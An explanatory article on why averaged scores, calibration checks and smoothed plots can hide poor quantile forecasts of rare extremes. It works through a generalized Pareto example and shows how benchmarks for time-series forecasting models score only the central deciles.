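# How good overall fit can hide poor quantile forecasts of rare extreme values

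## What is a quantile forecast, and how is it usually judged?

A quantile forecast is a value that an outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability, called the forecast's level and usually written τ. At τ = 0.5 the forecast is the median, and half of all outcomes should lie above it. At τ = 0.99 only one outcome in a hundred should lie above it. Levels this close to 1 are called tail levels. Banks forecast quantiles of their trading losses, and central banks publish forecasts from which one can read off quantiles of inflation.

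Most people know one quantile forecast, the "100-year flood". The U.S. Geological Survey's explainer *100 year flood* defines it as a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The year's highest flow therefore has a 99% chance of staying below it, so the 100-year flood is the quantile of the yearly peak at level 0.99. On a river where the 50-year flood is 10,000 cubic feet per second and the 100-year flood is 15,000, those two flows are the quantiles at levels 0.98 and 0.99. The name misleads people into expecting a century of safety after each such flood. If years are independent, a house that only floods of at least this size can reach has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰). Hydrologists estimate the 100-year flood from past records and revise it as new ones come in, especially after a huge flood.

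### Exceedances and coverage

An exceedance is an outcome above the forecast quantile, or below it when the lower tail is the concern. Coverage is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile, and it should equal the quantile's level. Someone who issues a 99% quantile every day for 1,000 days should see about 10 exceedances.

Checking coverage only requires counting, and it can catch a fault that an average error misses. Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026), in *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, took a neural network that estimates tree heights from satellite images and retrained its output layers to forecast the median height. On about 49,000 laser measurements, the old and new versions had the same mean absolute error, 1.90 metres. But the old version's estimates were too high in 58% of cases and the new version's in 50%, which is what a median requires.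 The old version was not trained to forecast a median, so its 58% is not a failure. Still, the comparison shows that two sets of forecasts can have the same average error and differ in coverage.

A forecaster who knows nothing about today's conditions can still achieve good coverage by issuing the long-run 99% quantile every day. The number of exceedances can be right even if they all fall in weeks that were foreseeably dangerous. So evaluators also score how close the forecasts come to the outcomes.

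### The pinball loss

The standard score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss, which *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) traces to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978. For a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss at level τ is

- τ(y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast,
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome is below it.

A lower loss is better. At the median, errors in both directions have a weight of one half, so the loss is half the absolute error. At level 0.99, the loss is 0.99 for a forecast one metre too low and 0.01 for one a metre too high.

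A small calculation shows why these lopsided weights single out the right quantile. Suppose a forecaster has issued the same 99% quantile for 1,000 cases, and 20 outcomes lie above it. Raising the forecast by one unit, small enough that it passes no outcome, brings it one unit closer to the 20 outcomes above, which removes 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 from the total loss. It also moves the forecast one unit further from the 980 outcomes below, which adds 980 × 0.01 = 9.8. The total loss falls by 10, so the original forecast was too low. If only 5 outcomes had been above it, the same step would have removed 4.95 and added 9.95, so the forecaster should have lowered the forecast instead. The two amounts balance, at 9.9 each, when exactly 10 outcomes lie above the forecast, which means coverage is 99%.

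In general, if F(q) is the true probability that the outcome is at or below q, the expected loss changes at the rate F(q) − τ as q rises. This rate is negative below the true quantile, zero at it and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest there. The same reasoning applies when the forecast depends on inputs such as satellite images or yesterday's prices. Schrödter and colleagues note that the true quantile given those inputs has the lowest expected pinball loss of any function of them. This is why people use the loss to train models as well as to evaluate them.

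### From one quantile to a whole distribution

Many forecasters issue a full probability distribution, which amounts to issuing a quantile at every level at once. The usual score for this is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *CRPS Learning* (2021) gives it in the form most useful here:

CRPS = 2 × (the pinball loss integrated over all levels from 0 to 1).

If a forecaster puts all the probability on a single value, every quantile equals that value, and the factor of 2 makes the CRPS equal to the absolute error. Some papers include the 2 in the pinball loss itself, so published losses can differ by that factor. An equivalent formula for the CRPS uses probabilities instead of quantiles. It integrates, over all values z, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z and a value that is 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 if not.

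In practice, people often replace the integral with an average over a grid of levels, and the choice of grid matters a good deal for judging forecasts of extremes. Schrödter and colleagues trained on eleven levels between 0.05 and 0.95. That is a sensible choice for mapping forests, but an average over those levels doesn't measure how good the forecasts are beyond the 95th percentile.

The CRPS is a proper score, which means that if outcomes follow a distribution G, no other forecast has a better expected score than G (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*). A forecaster who believes G therefore can't expect to improve their score by reporting something else. The pinball loss has the matching property for a single quantile, called consistency, which means that no other forecast has a lower expected loss than the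 true quantile.

A proper score guarantees only that the true forecast has the best expected score, not how much worse a wrong forecast will score. Wessel and colleagues also point out that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently. Nearly all real forecasts are imperfect, so it matters which proper score is used.

### Calibration and the PIT

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The usual check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than the one observed. If the forecast is a standard normal distribution and the outcome is 1.645, the PIT is 0.95. For a calibrated forecast of a continuous quantity, PIT values are uniform, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and half below 0.5. Evaluators draw a histogram of the PIT values from many cases and check whether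 it is flat. A U shape means that too many outcomes landed in the outer parts of the forecast distributions.

The PIT is at or below 0.99 exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast 99% quantile, and the same holds at other levels, so a uniform PIT means correct coverage at every level. Checking the PIT therefore has the same weakness as checking coverage. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) gives an example in which each outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean that itself varies from case to case as a standard normal variable. One forecaster knows the mean and forecasts a normal distribution around it with variance 1. The other doesn't, and always forecasts the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both have uniform PIT values, but the first forecaster's forecasts are more useful, and their pinball loss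 is correspondingly lower, by about 29% at every level.

### R¹, the quantile version of R²

That 29% is the first forecaster's R¹. Koenker and Machado (1999), in *Goodness of Fit and Related Inference Processes for Quantile Regression*, introduced this measure as the counterpart, for quantiles, of the familiar R² of ordinary regression. R² is the proportional reduction in squared error against a constant forecast. R¹ is the proportional reduction in pinball loss:

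R¹(τ) = 1 − V(τ) / V₀(τ),

where V is the total pinball loss of the forecasts and V₀ is the total for a forecaster who always issues the same value, the plain τ-quantile of the outcomes.

R¹ values look low to anyone used to R². Marcen-Gutierrez and Castillo-Mateo (2026) give the exact relation for the textbook case, in which all variables are jointly normal and the spread is constant, in *Spatially varying quantile downscaling of summer temperature from atmospheric circulation*. In that case, R¹ = 1 − √(1 − R²) at every quantile level, so an R² of 0.60 corresponds to an R¹ of only about 0.37. In the example of the two forecasters, R² is 0.50, and the formula gives the 29%. Outside the textbook case, R¹ varies with the level, so a good value at the median is no evidence of a good value at 0.99.

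When the model includes the constant forecast as a special case, R¹ lies between 0 and 1 on the data used to fit it. On new data it can be negative, which means that the constant would have done better. Marcen-Gutierrez and Castillo-Mateo modelled daily maximum summer temperatures at 40 Spanish weather stations and tested each version of the model on stations left out of the fitting. For the best version, the average R¹ at level 0.95 was 0.206 overall, 0.368 for stations in the interior and −0.085 for those on the Mediterranean coast. The constant was a tough benchmark because it used each station's own temperature record, which was not used to fit the model. Still, the overall average hides the fact that the forecasts for the Mediterranean coast were worse than a constant.

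Koenker dislikes such summaries. In *question*, a reply on a mailing list for users of the statistics language R, Koenker (2013) explained that the quantile regression software Koenker wrote doesn't compute one because "R-squared is evil". The reply still gave the formula for R¹ for those who want it.

### Why extremes are rare for an evaluator

All these tools average or count over cases, and few cases exceed a very high quantile. If a forecast is right, n cases contain on average n(1 − τ) exceedances. A thousand cases give 500 exceedances of the median, 10 of the 99% quantile and 1 of the 99.9% quantile. The USGS asks for at least ten years of records before hydrologists estimate how often floods recur. Thirty years would be better, but even a 30-year record contains on average only 0.3 exceedances of the 100-year flood.

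Even a long record can contain few extreme values. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, use summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, a record with 3,311 days of more than 2 millimetres of rain. About 33 of those days lie above the 99% quantile and about 3 above the 99.9% quantile. These small counts matter because, in the words of the subtitle of *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), "the number of exceedances is the sample size".

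### A worked example

An invented case makes it possible to know the truth and see exactly how wrong a forecast is. It needs one more piece of theory, the generalized Pareto distribution. Take any high threshold and look only at the outcomes above it. The amount by which such an outcome passes the threshold is its excess. As Belzile and Davison explain, under mild conditions the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. In that family the probability that an excess is larger than x is

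(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is above 0, very large values stay fairly likely. When ξ is below 0, outcomes have an upper limit. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), the exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks much faster than one with positive shape.

In the worked example, outcomes follow the standard normal distribution up to its 95th percentile, 1.645. The remaining 5% lie above that point, and their excesses over it follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale 1 and shape 0.25. The forecast's only error is to set the shape to 0, which makes its tail exponential with scale 1. A more naive forecast that used the normal distribution throughout would put the 99% quantile at 2.33, well below the forecast here.

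The forecast probability of an outcome above 1.645 + x is 0.05 × e^(−x). Setting this to 0.01 gives x = 1.61, so the forecast 99% quantile is 3.25. The true probability is 0.05 × (1 + x/4)^(−4), which falls to 0.01 only at x = 1.98, so the true quantile is 3.63. Putting x = 1.61 into the true formula gives 0.0129, so outcomes exceed the forecast 99% quantile 1.29% of the time. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

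| Level | True quantile | Forecast quantile | Intended share of exceedances | Actual share of exceedances | Actual ÷ intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |
| 0.975 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 2.5% | 2.64% | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 3.63 | 3.25 | 1% | 1.29% | 1.29 |
| 0.995 | 4.76 | 3.95 | 0.5% | 0.81% | 1.62 |
| 0.999 | 8.28 | 5.56 | 0.1% | 0.33% | 3.27 |
| 0.9999 | 16.56 | 7.86 | 0.01% | 0.12% | 11.8 |

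Every quantile up to level 0.95 is exact, and so is its coverage. The error is still slight at 0.975, but it grows quickly at higher levels. If the cases were years and the outcomes were floods, a flood the forecaster expects once in 1,000 years would occur about every 306 years, and one expected once in 10,000 years would occur about every 850.

The gap widens because the scale of the excesses grows with the threshold in the true distribution but stays at 1 in the forecast. Belzile and Davison state that the excesses above any higher threshold are again generalized Pareto with the same shape, ξ, but their scale grows by ξ for every unit the threshold rises. In the true distribution that is a quarter of a unit each time, so the further out an outcome already is, the further beyond it the next one may lie.

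## Why does an average score barely register errors in the tail?

In the worked example, outcomes exceed the forecast 99.99% quantile almost twelve times as often as they should, yet the forecast's expected CRPS is within 0.01% of the best possible. One reason is that tail levels contribute very little to an average over levels, even when the forecast is perfect. The other is that the CRPS squares the errors in the forecast probabilities, and those errors are already small numbers in the tail.

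### How little the tail levels weigh

Suppose outcomes are standard normal and a forecaster issues the true quantile q at level τ. The average amount by which outcomes exceed q, counting zero for those that don't, is φ(q) − (1 − τ)q, where φ(q) is the normal density at q. The average amount by which they fall short of q, counted the same way, is φ(q) + τq. The pinball loss weights the first amount by τ and the second by 1 − τ. The τ(1 − τ)q terms cancel in the sum, so the expected loss is φ(q).

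That makes the expected loss 0.40 at the median, 0.18 at level 0.9, 0.027 at 0.99 and 0.0034 at 0.999. Cutting the loss at the median by 1% would lower the total by more than removing the entire loss at level 0.999.

The CRPS of this perfect forecast is 0.564. Quantile levels between 0.25 and 0.75 contribute 66% of that score, while levels above 0.95 contribute 1% and levels above 0.99 only 0.05%.

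The table below shows the same calculation for the worked example. The losses are somewhat larger than in the normal case because the outcomes have a heavier tail.

| Level | Expected loss of the true quantile | Expected loss of the forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.422 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.217 | 0.217 | none |
| 0.975 | 0.0985 | 0.0986 | 0.04% |
| 0.99 | 0.0557 | 0.0563 | 0.9% |
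| 0.995 | 0.0354 | 0.0366 | 3.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.0118 | 0.0141 | 20% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0023 | 0.0048 | 110% |

The increase at 0.99 is easy to check by hand. As the forecast quantile rises, the expected loss changes at a rate equal to the true coverage minus the level. That rate is −0.0029 at the forecast quantile, 3.25, and shrinks to zero at the true quantile, 3.63. The extra loss is therefore roughly the area of a triangle, half of 0.37 × 0.0029, or about 0.0005, which is 0.9% of a loss of 0.0557.

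So the pinball loss at a single high level does show the error, but averaging over many levels hides it. The average over all 99 percentiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, rises by about 0.002%. The average over the nine deciles, from 0.1 to 0.9, doesn't rise because all nine of those quantiles are exactly right.

### The CRPS squares small probabilities

The second reason is clearest in the other formula for the CRPS, the one that integrates squared differences in probability. If F(z) and G(z) are the forecast and true probabilities of an outcome at or below z, the expected squared difference at z is

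G(z)(1 − G(z)) + (F(z) − G(z))².

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast. Integrated over z, it is the expected CRPS of the perfect forecast. The second term is the penalty for being wrong:

expected CRPS of F − expected CRPS of G = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz.

In the worked example, F and G are identical up to 1.645. The gap between them is widest near an outcome of 3.80, where the forecast probability of a larger outcome is 0.58% and the true one 0.89%. That widest gap is 0.0031, and its square is 0.00001. With x as the distance beyond 1.645, the whole penalty is

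0.05² × ∫ (e^(−x) − (1 + x/4)^(−4))² dx = 0.0025 × 0.0129 = 0.00003.

The perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.61, so the score worsens by about 0.005%.

Suppose a second forecaster gets the shape of the whole distribution right, including the tail, but places all of it about 0.011 too high. Outcomes have a standard deviation of roughly 1, so this shift is negligible for most purposes. The second forecaster still receives the same CRPS penalty as the first.

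The CRPS depends on the differences between forecast and true probabilities, not their ratios. At a given value of z, the penalty for forecasting 0.01% when the truth is 0.12% is the same as for forecasting 50% when the truth is 50.11%. This is reasonable for someone who cares about the typical error, but it is a poor guide for an engineer designing a dam, for whom a factor of twelve in the frequency of overtopping matters a great deal.

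### Which levels do benchmarks score?

Some of the most widely used forecasting benchmarks don't score the tail at all. They compare time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of series so that they can forecast new series without further training. *t₀* (2026), a technical report on one family of these models, describes GIFT-Eval as the standard benchmark. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks and reports an approximate CRPS, the average of the pinball losses at the nine deciles. TIME scores its 98 tasks the same way. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses the same nine levels for its 100 tasks, as does *IND-Eval* (2026) for industrial data. All four would give the worked example's forecast a perfect mark.

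Even research on calibration tends not to test extreme quantiles. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of these models' calibration, covers only levels 0.1 and 0.9 in its section on tail forecasting and leaves levels such as 0.001 and 0.999 to future work. Benchmarks for tabular data often don't score quantiles at all. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, point out that two leading benchmarks, TabArena and TALENT, judge regression mainly by root mean squared error and R², although some of the models they compare output whole distributions.

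Epidemic forecasters do better in this respect. They use the weighted interval score, which combines several prediction intervals, and *Comparing tail forecasts* lists the score's outer quantiles as one example of rare-event forecasts. But including outer levels has limited benefit if the score averages them with all the others, as the 0.002% above shows.

Developers can neglect whatever a benchmark leaves out without losing rank. The model t0-alpha outputs five quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and is not trained to predict any outside that range. If a user requests the 0.99 quantile, the released software returns the 0.9 quantile. TiRex, a competing model, does the same. Chronos-2, another competitor, learned 21 quantile levels, including 0.01 and 0.99. The technical report tests all three models on twelve of the GIFT-Eval tasks. It also tests a version of t0-alpha with exponential tails, which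 are extrapolated by a simple formula from the two outermost quantiles on each side.

| Model | GIFT-Eval CRPS, all 97 tasks (lower is better) | Share of outcomes above the "99%" quantile, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.4854 | 1.6% |
| TiRex | 0.4885 | 10.7% |
| t0-alpha, as released | 0.4941 | 11.1% |
| t0-alpha with exponential tails | 0.4941 | 2.4% |

The benchmark scores of Chronos-2 and TiRex differ by less than 1%, yet outcomes exceed TiRex's 99% quantile forecast nearly seven times as often as they exceed Chronos-2's. But TiRex is better calibrated between the 10% and 90% quantiles. That interval contains 79% of outcomes for TiRex, close to the intended 80%, and only 74% for Chronos-2.

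The last two rows show this even more clearly. Over all 97 tasks, the exponential tails nearly halved t0-alpha's normalised pinball loss at level 0.99, from 0.164 to 0.088. The benchmark score stayed the same because it uses only quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9, which the formula doesn't change.

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that reliable extreme quantiles generally require retraining a model on tail levels. The t0-alpha experiment suggests that a formula can partly achieve this without retraining. Still, 2.4% is more than twice the intended 1%, and a formula set by the 75% and 90% quantiles would probably do worse further out, where it has to extrapolate more.

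### When a few errors decide the average

An average can also fail in the opposite way, when a few huge errors make up most of it. The simplest cause is a difference in scale. Suppose one shop sells 10,000 items a day, 99 others sell 10 each, and every forecast is off by 10%. The large shop's error is 1,000 items, while the small shops' errors add up to 99. The large shop therefore accounts for 91% of the summed error, and the ranking of two forecasters depends almost entirely on which one did better for that shop.

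Shchur and colleagues avoid this by dividing each series' loss by a simple seasonal forecast's average past error on that series. They note that the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions scaled their scores in an equivalent way. GIFT-Eval's measure, by contrast, adds up the losses within a dataset and then divides by the total size of the outcomes, so large series count for more.

Scaling scores against a baseline doesn't help when a model does very badly on one task. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, expresses each model's CRPS relative to a simple baseline, so 1 means no better than the baseline. On quarterly data, 20 of the 21 entries lie between 0.79 and 1.13, and the other is 120. A model that scored 0.8 on 96 tasks and 120 on one more would have an ordinary mean of 2.03, twice as bad as the baseline, but a geometric mean of 0.84, which is better than the baseline.

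GIFT-Eval and fev-bench both take the geometric mean of error ratios across tasks, and fev-bench also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. These choices keep one broken task from distorting a ranking, but they also make a catastrophic failure on that task look minor, which is a problem for users worried about such failures.

Heavy-tailed outcomes cause the same trouble within a single series. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) shows that the CRPS grows one for one with very large outcomes, so the scores have the same heavy tail as the data. If the shape ξ is 0.5 or more, the scores have infinite variance and their average converges very slowly. Squared error is worse, because one error of 100 counts as much as 10,000 errors of 1. The pinball loss grows only in proportion to the error, which makes it more robust to outliers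 (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*).

But chance still affects comparisons at a tail level, even when the score is robust to outliers. In the worked example, the forecast 99% quantile is 3.25 and the true one is 3.63. The true quantile's loss is 0.0037 higher whenever the outcome is below both, because it is further away, and 0.37 lower whenever the outcome is above both. A single large outcome therefore cancels the advantage that the wrong forecast builds up over 99 ordinary ones, so the result depends on how many large outcomes the sample happens to contain. If cases are independent, the wrong forecast has the lower average loss in about 45% of samples of 250 cases and about a third of samples of 1,000.

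Real financial data show a similar pattern. *Comparing tail forecasts* scored six models of losses on seven stock indices. When two models were compared over 250-day windows, the tests mostly favoured the less conservative one, which forecast smaller losses, but that ranking often did not hold on the remaining days. A model that understates risk scores slightly better on every quiet day, and a short window may contain few of the days with large losses that would cancel this advantage.

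### No proper score can certify the tail

No score, whether the CRPS or an alternative, can always detect a wrong tail, at least if "wrong tail" means one that behaves differently from the truth beyond some point, however far out that point is.

Taillardat and colleagues first showed this for the CRPS, including tail-weighted versions. Their construction, which the worked example uses, keeps the true distribution up to some threshold u and attaches any lighter or heavier tail beyond it. Beyond u, the forecast and true exceedance probabilities are both at most 1 − G(u), so their squared difference is tiny. Moving u further out makes the penalty as small as one likes, while the tail beyond u stays as wrong as before.

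Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to every proper score with finite expected values. Suppose a distribution F has a heavier tail than the true distribution G, meaning that F's probability of exceeding z, divided by G's, grows without limit as z rises. They proved that for any margin, however small, some forecast also has a heavier tail than G in this sense, yet has an expected score within that margin of the best possible.

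The proof uses a forecast that mixes F, with a small weight λ, and G, with weight 1 − λ. However small λ is, F's part dominates far enough out, so the mixture has the wrong tail. The remaining step is to show that the mixture scores almost as well as G.

Imagine for a moment that outcomes really come from the mixture. The score is proper, so the mixture is then the best forecast and G can't beat it. In this imagined world, a share 1 − λ of outcomes come from G, and on those the mixture does somewhat worse than G. It has to make up for that on the share λ that come from F. But on those outcomes it can't do better than F itself, so its advantage over G is limited. Writing S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow B, with lower scores better, this gives

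S(mixture, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The bracket is a fixed number, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. The CRPS penalty shrinks faster, with the square of λ, because the mixture differs from G by λ(F − G). A weight of one in a thousand on F therefore incurs a millionth of the penalty for issuing F outright.

The theorem applies to one score at a time, so using several scores might avoid the problem. A forecast that does almost as well as G on one score might do badly on another. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) considers using a collection of proper scores and looking at the worst result. Suppose some collection could detect every heavier-tailed forecast, meaning that each one did worse than G by at least a fixed amount ε on at least one score. This would have to hold for the mixtures too.

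Rearranging the inequality above shows that a mixture with weight λ can fall short by ε only if the bracket is at least ε(1 − λ)/λ for that score. When λ is 0.001, this bound is 999ε, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. So if outcomes followed F, forecasting G would be infinitely bad by the worst score in the collection. This cannot happen with a finite set of scores whose expected values are finite, so no such set can detect every wrong tail.

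An infinite collection of proper scores might distinguish correct tails from incorrect ones, but Allen and colleagues describe the result as "all or nothing" because it would not show which of two incorrect tails is better. Ranking imperfect forecasts is the main reason for using proper scores, so Allen and colleagues see no gain in using them this way.

### What a score at a fixed level can still detect

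These theorems concern how a tail behaves in the limit. Most users need something less demanding, such as the 99% or 99.9% quantile, and the pinball loss at that level is a suitable score for it. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that some other descriptions of the tail also have suitable scores when scored together with the quantile. One example is expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond the quantile, which has no suitable score on its own.

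Brehmer and Strokorb acknowledge that the limiting properties are often only a tool for extrapolating to a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and that these quantities are easier to score.

Suppose the forecaster's mistake in the worked example began at the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th, with the same true and forecast excesses beyond it. The CRPS penalty would fall by a factor of 2,500, to about 0.00000001. The expected pinball loss at 0.999 would be as low as possible, since that quantile would now be right. But outcomes would exceed the forecast 99.99% quantile 1.62 times as often as intended, and the expected pinball loss at that level would be higher as a result. At any chosen level, a wrong quantile always worsens the expected pinball loss, but the loss at that level cannot detect errors that begin further out in the tail.

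To show why the shape of a tail matters, Taillardat and colleagues compare two generalized Pareto distributions that both have a median of 1, with shape parameters of 1 and 1.1. The 100-year level is 99 for the first and 138 for the second, which would be a difference of 39 metres if these were water levels in metres. That is a good reason to care about the shape, but the pinball loss at quantile level 0.99 can detect this difference.

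Taillardat and colleagues simulated exponential outcomes whose scale varied from case to case. One forecaster knew the scale but multiplied it by 1.8. Another ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, which has a heavier type of tail. Over a million cases, the first forecaster's average CRPS was 23% above the ideal and the second's was 14% above. Taillardat and colleagues argue that the first should rank closer to the ideal because an exponential tail is the right type. But this forecaster's 99% quantile is always 1.8 times too high, and only about one outcome in 4,000 exceeds it. Someone who needed that quantile would have reason to complain, even though the tail is the right type.

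Scoring a single tail level can reveal large differences between models. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) forecasts how badly economic growth might turn out, so the lower tail is the one that matters. At level 0.01, its model's pinball loss averaged 0.49 times that of a simpler model that treats each country separately, the largest improvement at any level. For Spain the ratio was 0.084. Only one outcome in a hundred should fall below the forecast at this level, so Spain's ratio may depend on very few observations, and the average across countries is the safer figure.

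For someone who needs the limiting shape of the tail, *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) proposes scoring ratios of the largest observations. The method divides each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest, which serves as the threshold. If the tail is heavy, these ratios approximately follow a distribution that depends only on the shape, and an ordinary proper score can compare each model's implied shape with them. The threshold rises as the sample grows, so the score assesses ever more extreme parts of the tail, which a score with a fixed threshold can't do.

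The method applies only to heavy tails, and the user has to choose a k small enough for the approximation to hold but large enough to leave some data. When it scores only the limiting shape, it also ignores scale, so a forecaster whose extreme quantiles were all double the correct values would get the same score as one who had them right. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger therefore also offer a version that scores each model's actual distribution above the threshold. They ranked five candidate tails for car-accident injury claims, then repeated the ranking on subgroups of policyholders. One way of splitting the data gave the same ranking as the full sample, but another gave a different ranking, which they interpret as a sign that the subgroups have different tails.

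## What can a smoothed plot of observed against predicted quantiles hide?

An average score gives little information about the tail, so evaluators usually also plot forecasts against outcomes, which can show where a forecast goes wrong. But most common plots group, smooth or rescale the cases in ways that make the extreme ones hard to see, and several would make the worked example's forecast look nearly perfect.

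### Q–Q plots, PIT histograms and P–P plots

A quantile–quantile plot, or Q–Q plot, compares the sorted outcomes with the quantiles of the forecast distribution. With 1,000 cases, for example, the 990th smallest outcome is plotted against the forecast quantile at a level of about 0.99. If the forecast is right, the points lie close to the diagonal. In the worked example, the points follow the diagonal up to 1.645 and then tend to bend upwards, because the forecast quantiles beyond that point are too low.

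This version of the plot needs a single forecast distribution for all cases. When the forecast changes from case to case, evaluators usually draw a PIT histogram instead. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate and describe three shapes the histogram can take. A U often means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a triangle means that they are biased.

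With 20 bins, the histogram for the worked example is exactly flat in expectation, because every quantile up to level 0.95 is correct. The error only affects how the outcomes are spread within the last bin.

With 100 bins, the last bar would contain 1.29% of cases instead of 1%, and the four bars before it would each contain between 0.90% and 0.98%. But in a sample of 1,000, the last bar would contain about 13 cases instead of 10, and chance alone typically changes a count of that size by about 3.

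A probability–probability plot, or P–P plot, avoids bins. For every value u between 0 and 1, it shows the share of PIT values at or below u, which should equal u. But it shows the tail poorly, because the top 1% of cases get only 1% of each axis. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, the worked example's largest gap in probability, 0.0031, puts the curve 0.3 millimetres from the diagonal, which the thickness of the line could cover.

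### Why the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses the tail

A formal test of the same gap does little better. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a forecast if the largest vertical distance between the P–P curve and the diagonal is greater than chance would explain. For n independent cases and the usual 5% significance level, the critical distance is about 1.36/√n. It falls to 0.0031, the gap in the worked example, only at about 190,000 cases, or 520 years of daily data, and even then detection would be far from certain.

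The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak in the tails because it uses the same critical distance at every level, although chance variation is much smaller in the tails. For a calibrated forecast, the share of PIT values at or below u has a standard deviation of √(u(1 − u)/n), which is 0.5/√n at the median and about 0.1/√n at level 0.99. The critical distance of 1.36/√n is therefore 2.7 standard deviations at the median and almost 14 at level 0.99.

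With 1,000 cases, the critical distance is 0.043. Outcomes could exceed the 99% quantile 5% of the time, five times as often as they should, and the gap at that level would be 0.04, too small for the test to reject the forecast. A 99% quantile that is much too high is even harder to detect, because the gap would be only 0.01 even if no outcome ever exceeded it.

The Anderson–Darling test corrects for this by dividing the squared gap at each level by u(1 − u). Its statistic is

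A² = n × ∫ (Fₙ(u) − u)² / (u(1 − u)) du,

where Fₙ(u) is the share of PIT values at or below u. A gap at 0.99 now counts 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median. In the worked example, the expected value of A² reaches the 5% critical value, 2.49, at about 45,000 cases. That is roughly a quarter of what the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs, but it is still more than 120 years of daily data.

The improvement is limited because the weights only cancel out the difference in chance variation between levels. For a calibrated forecast, every level then contributes equally to the expected value of A², so levels above 0.95 contribute only 5% of it.

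Both tests also assume the cases are independent. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that errors in forecasts made on the same date may be correlated, which would violate the Anderson–Darling test's assumptions.

### Quantile reliability diagrams

The plots so far pool all cases, whatever the forecast was. A quantile reliability diagram is a stricter test because it separates cases by the size of the forecast. For one level, say 0.99, it compares the forecast quantile, on the horizontal axis, with the observed 99% quantile of the outcomes that followed forecasts of about that size. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, those forecasts were too low.

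Forecasts seldom repeat exactly, so evaluators have to combine cases with similar forecasts. They can sort the forecasts into bins and compute the observed quantile in each bin, or they can use local regression, which estimates the quantile at each point from the surrounding cases and gives the nearest ones the most weight. With either method, they have to choose how wide a range of forecasts to combine.

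The number of bins can greatly change how a plot looks. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plotted 86 daily forecasts of the probability of rain in Niamey, Niger, against how often it rained. The diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different.

Isotonic regression removes the choice by assuming only that the observed quantile never falls as the forecast rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it. Here are six invented cases, sorted by forecast:

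| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Outcome | 12 | 25 | 31 | 18 | 70 | 45 |
| Isotonic fit, median | 12 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Isotonic fit, 99% quantile | 12 | 25 | 31 | 31 | 70 | 70 |

For the median, the algorithm starts with each outcome as its own group. Whenever a group's value is followed by a lower one, it pools the two groups and gives every case in them the median of their outcomes. If the number of cases is even, it uses the lower of the two middle values. The 31 comes before an 18, so the algorithm pools them and gives both cases 18. The 25 now comes before the group's 18, so it joins the group, and all three cases get 25, the median of 25, 31 and 18. The 70 comes before a 45, so the algorithm pools them and gives both cases 45. The resulting sequence never falls, so the algorithm stops.

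Gneiting and Resin show how to apply this algorithm to quantiles and many other kinds of forecast. For quantiles, it produces a non-decreasing sequence, and no other such sequence has a lower total pinball loss on the same data. The flat stretches of the sequence act as bins, and the data determine their edges.

The outcome of 70 is not visible in the median fit, which would be the same if that outcome had been 7,000. The fit at level 0.99 follows the same steps but uses each group's 99% quantile instead of its median. In any group of fewer than 100 cases, that quantile is the largest outcome. The fit for the six cases is therefore a running maximum, and the single outcome of 70 determines the upper end of the curve.

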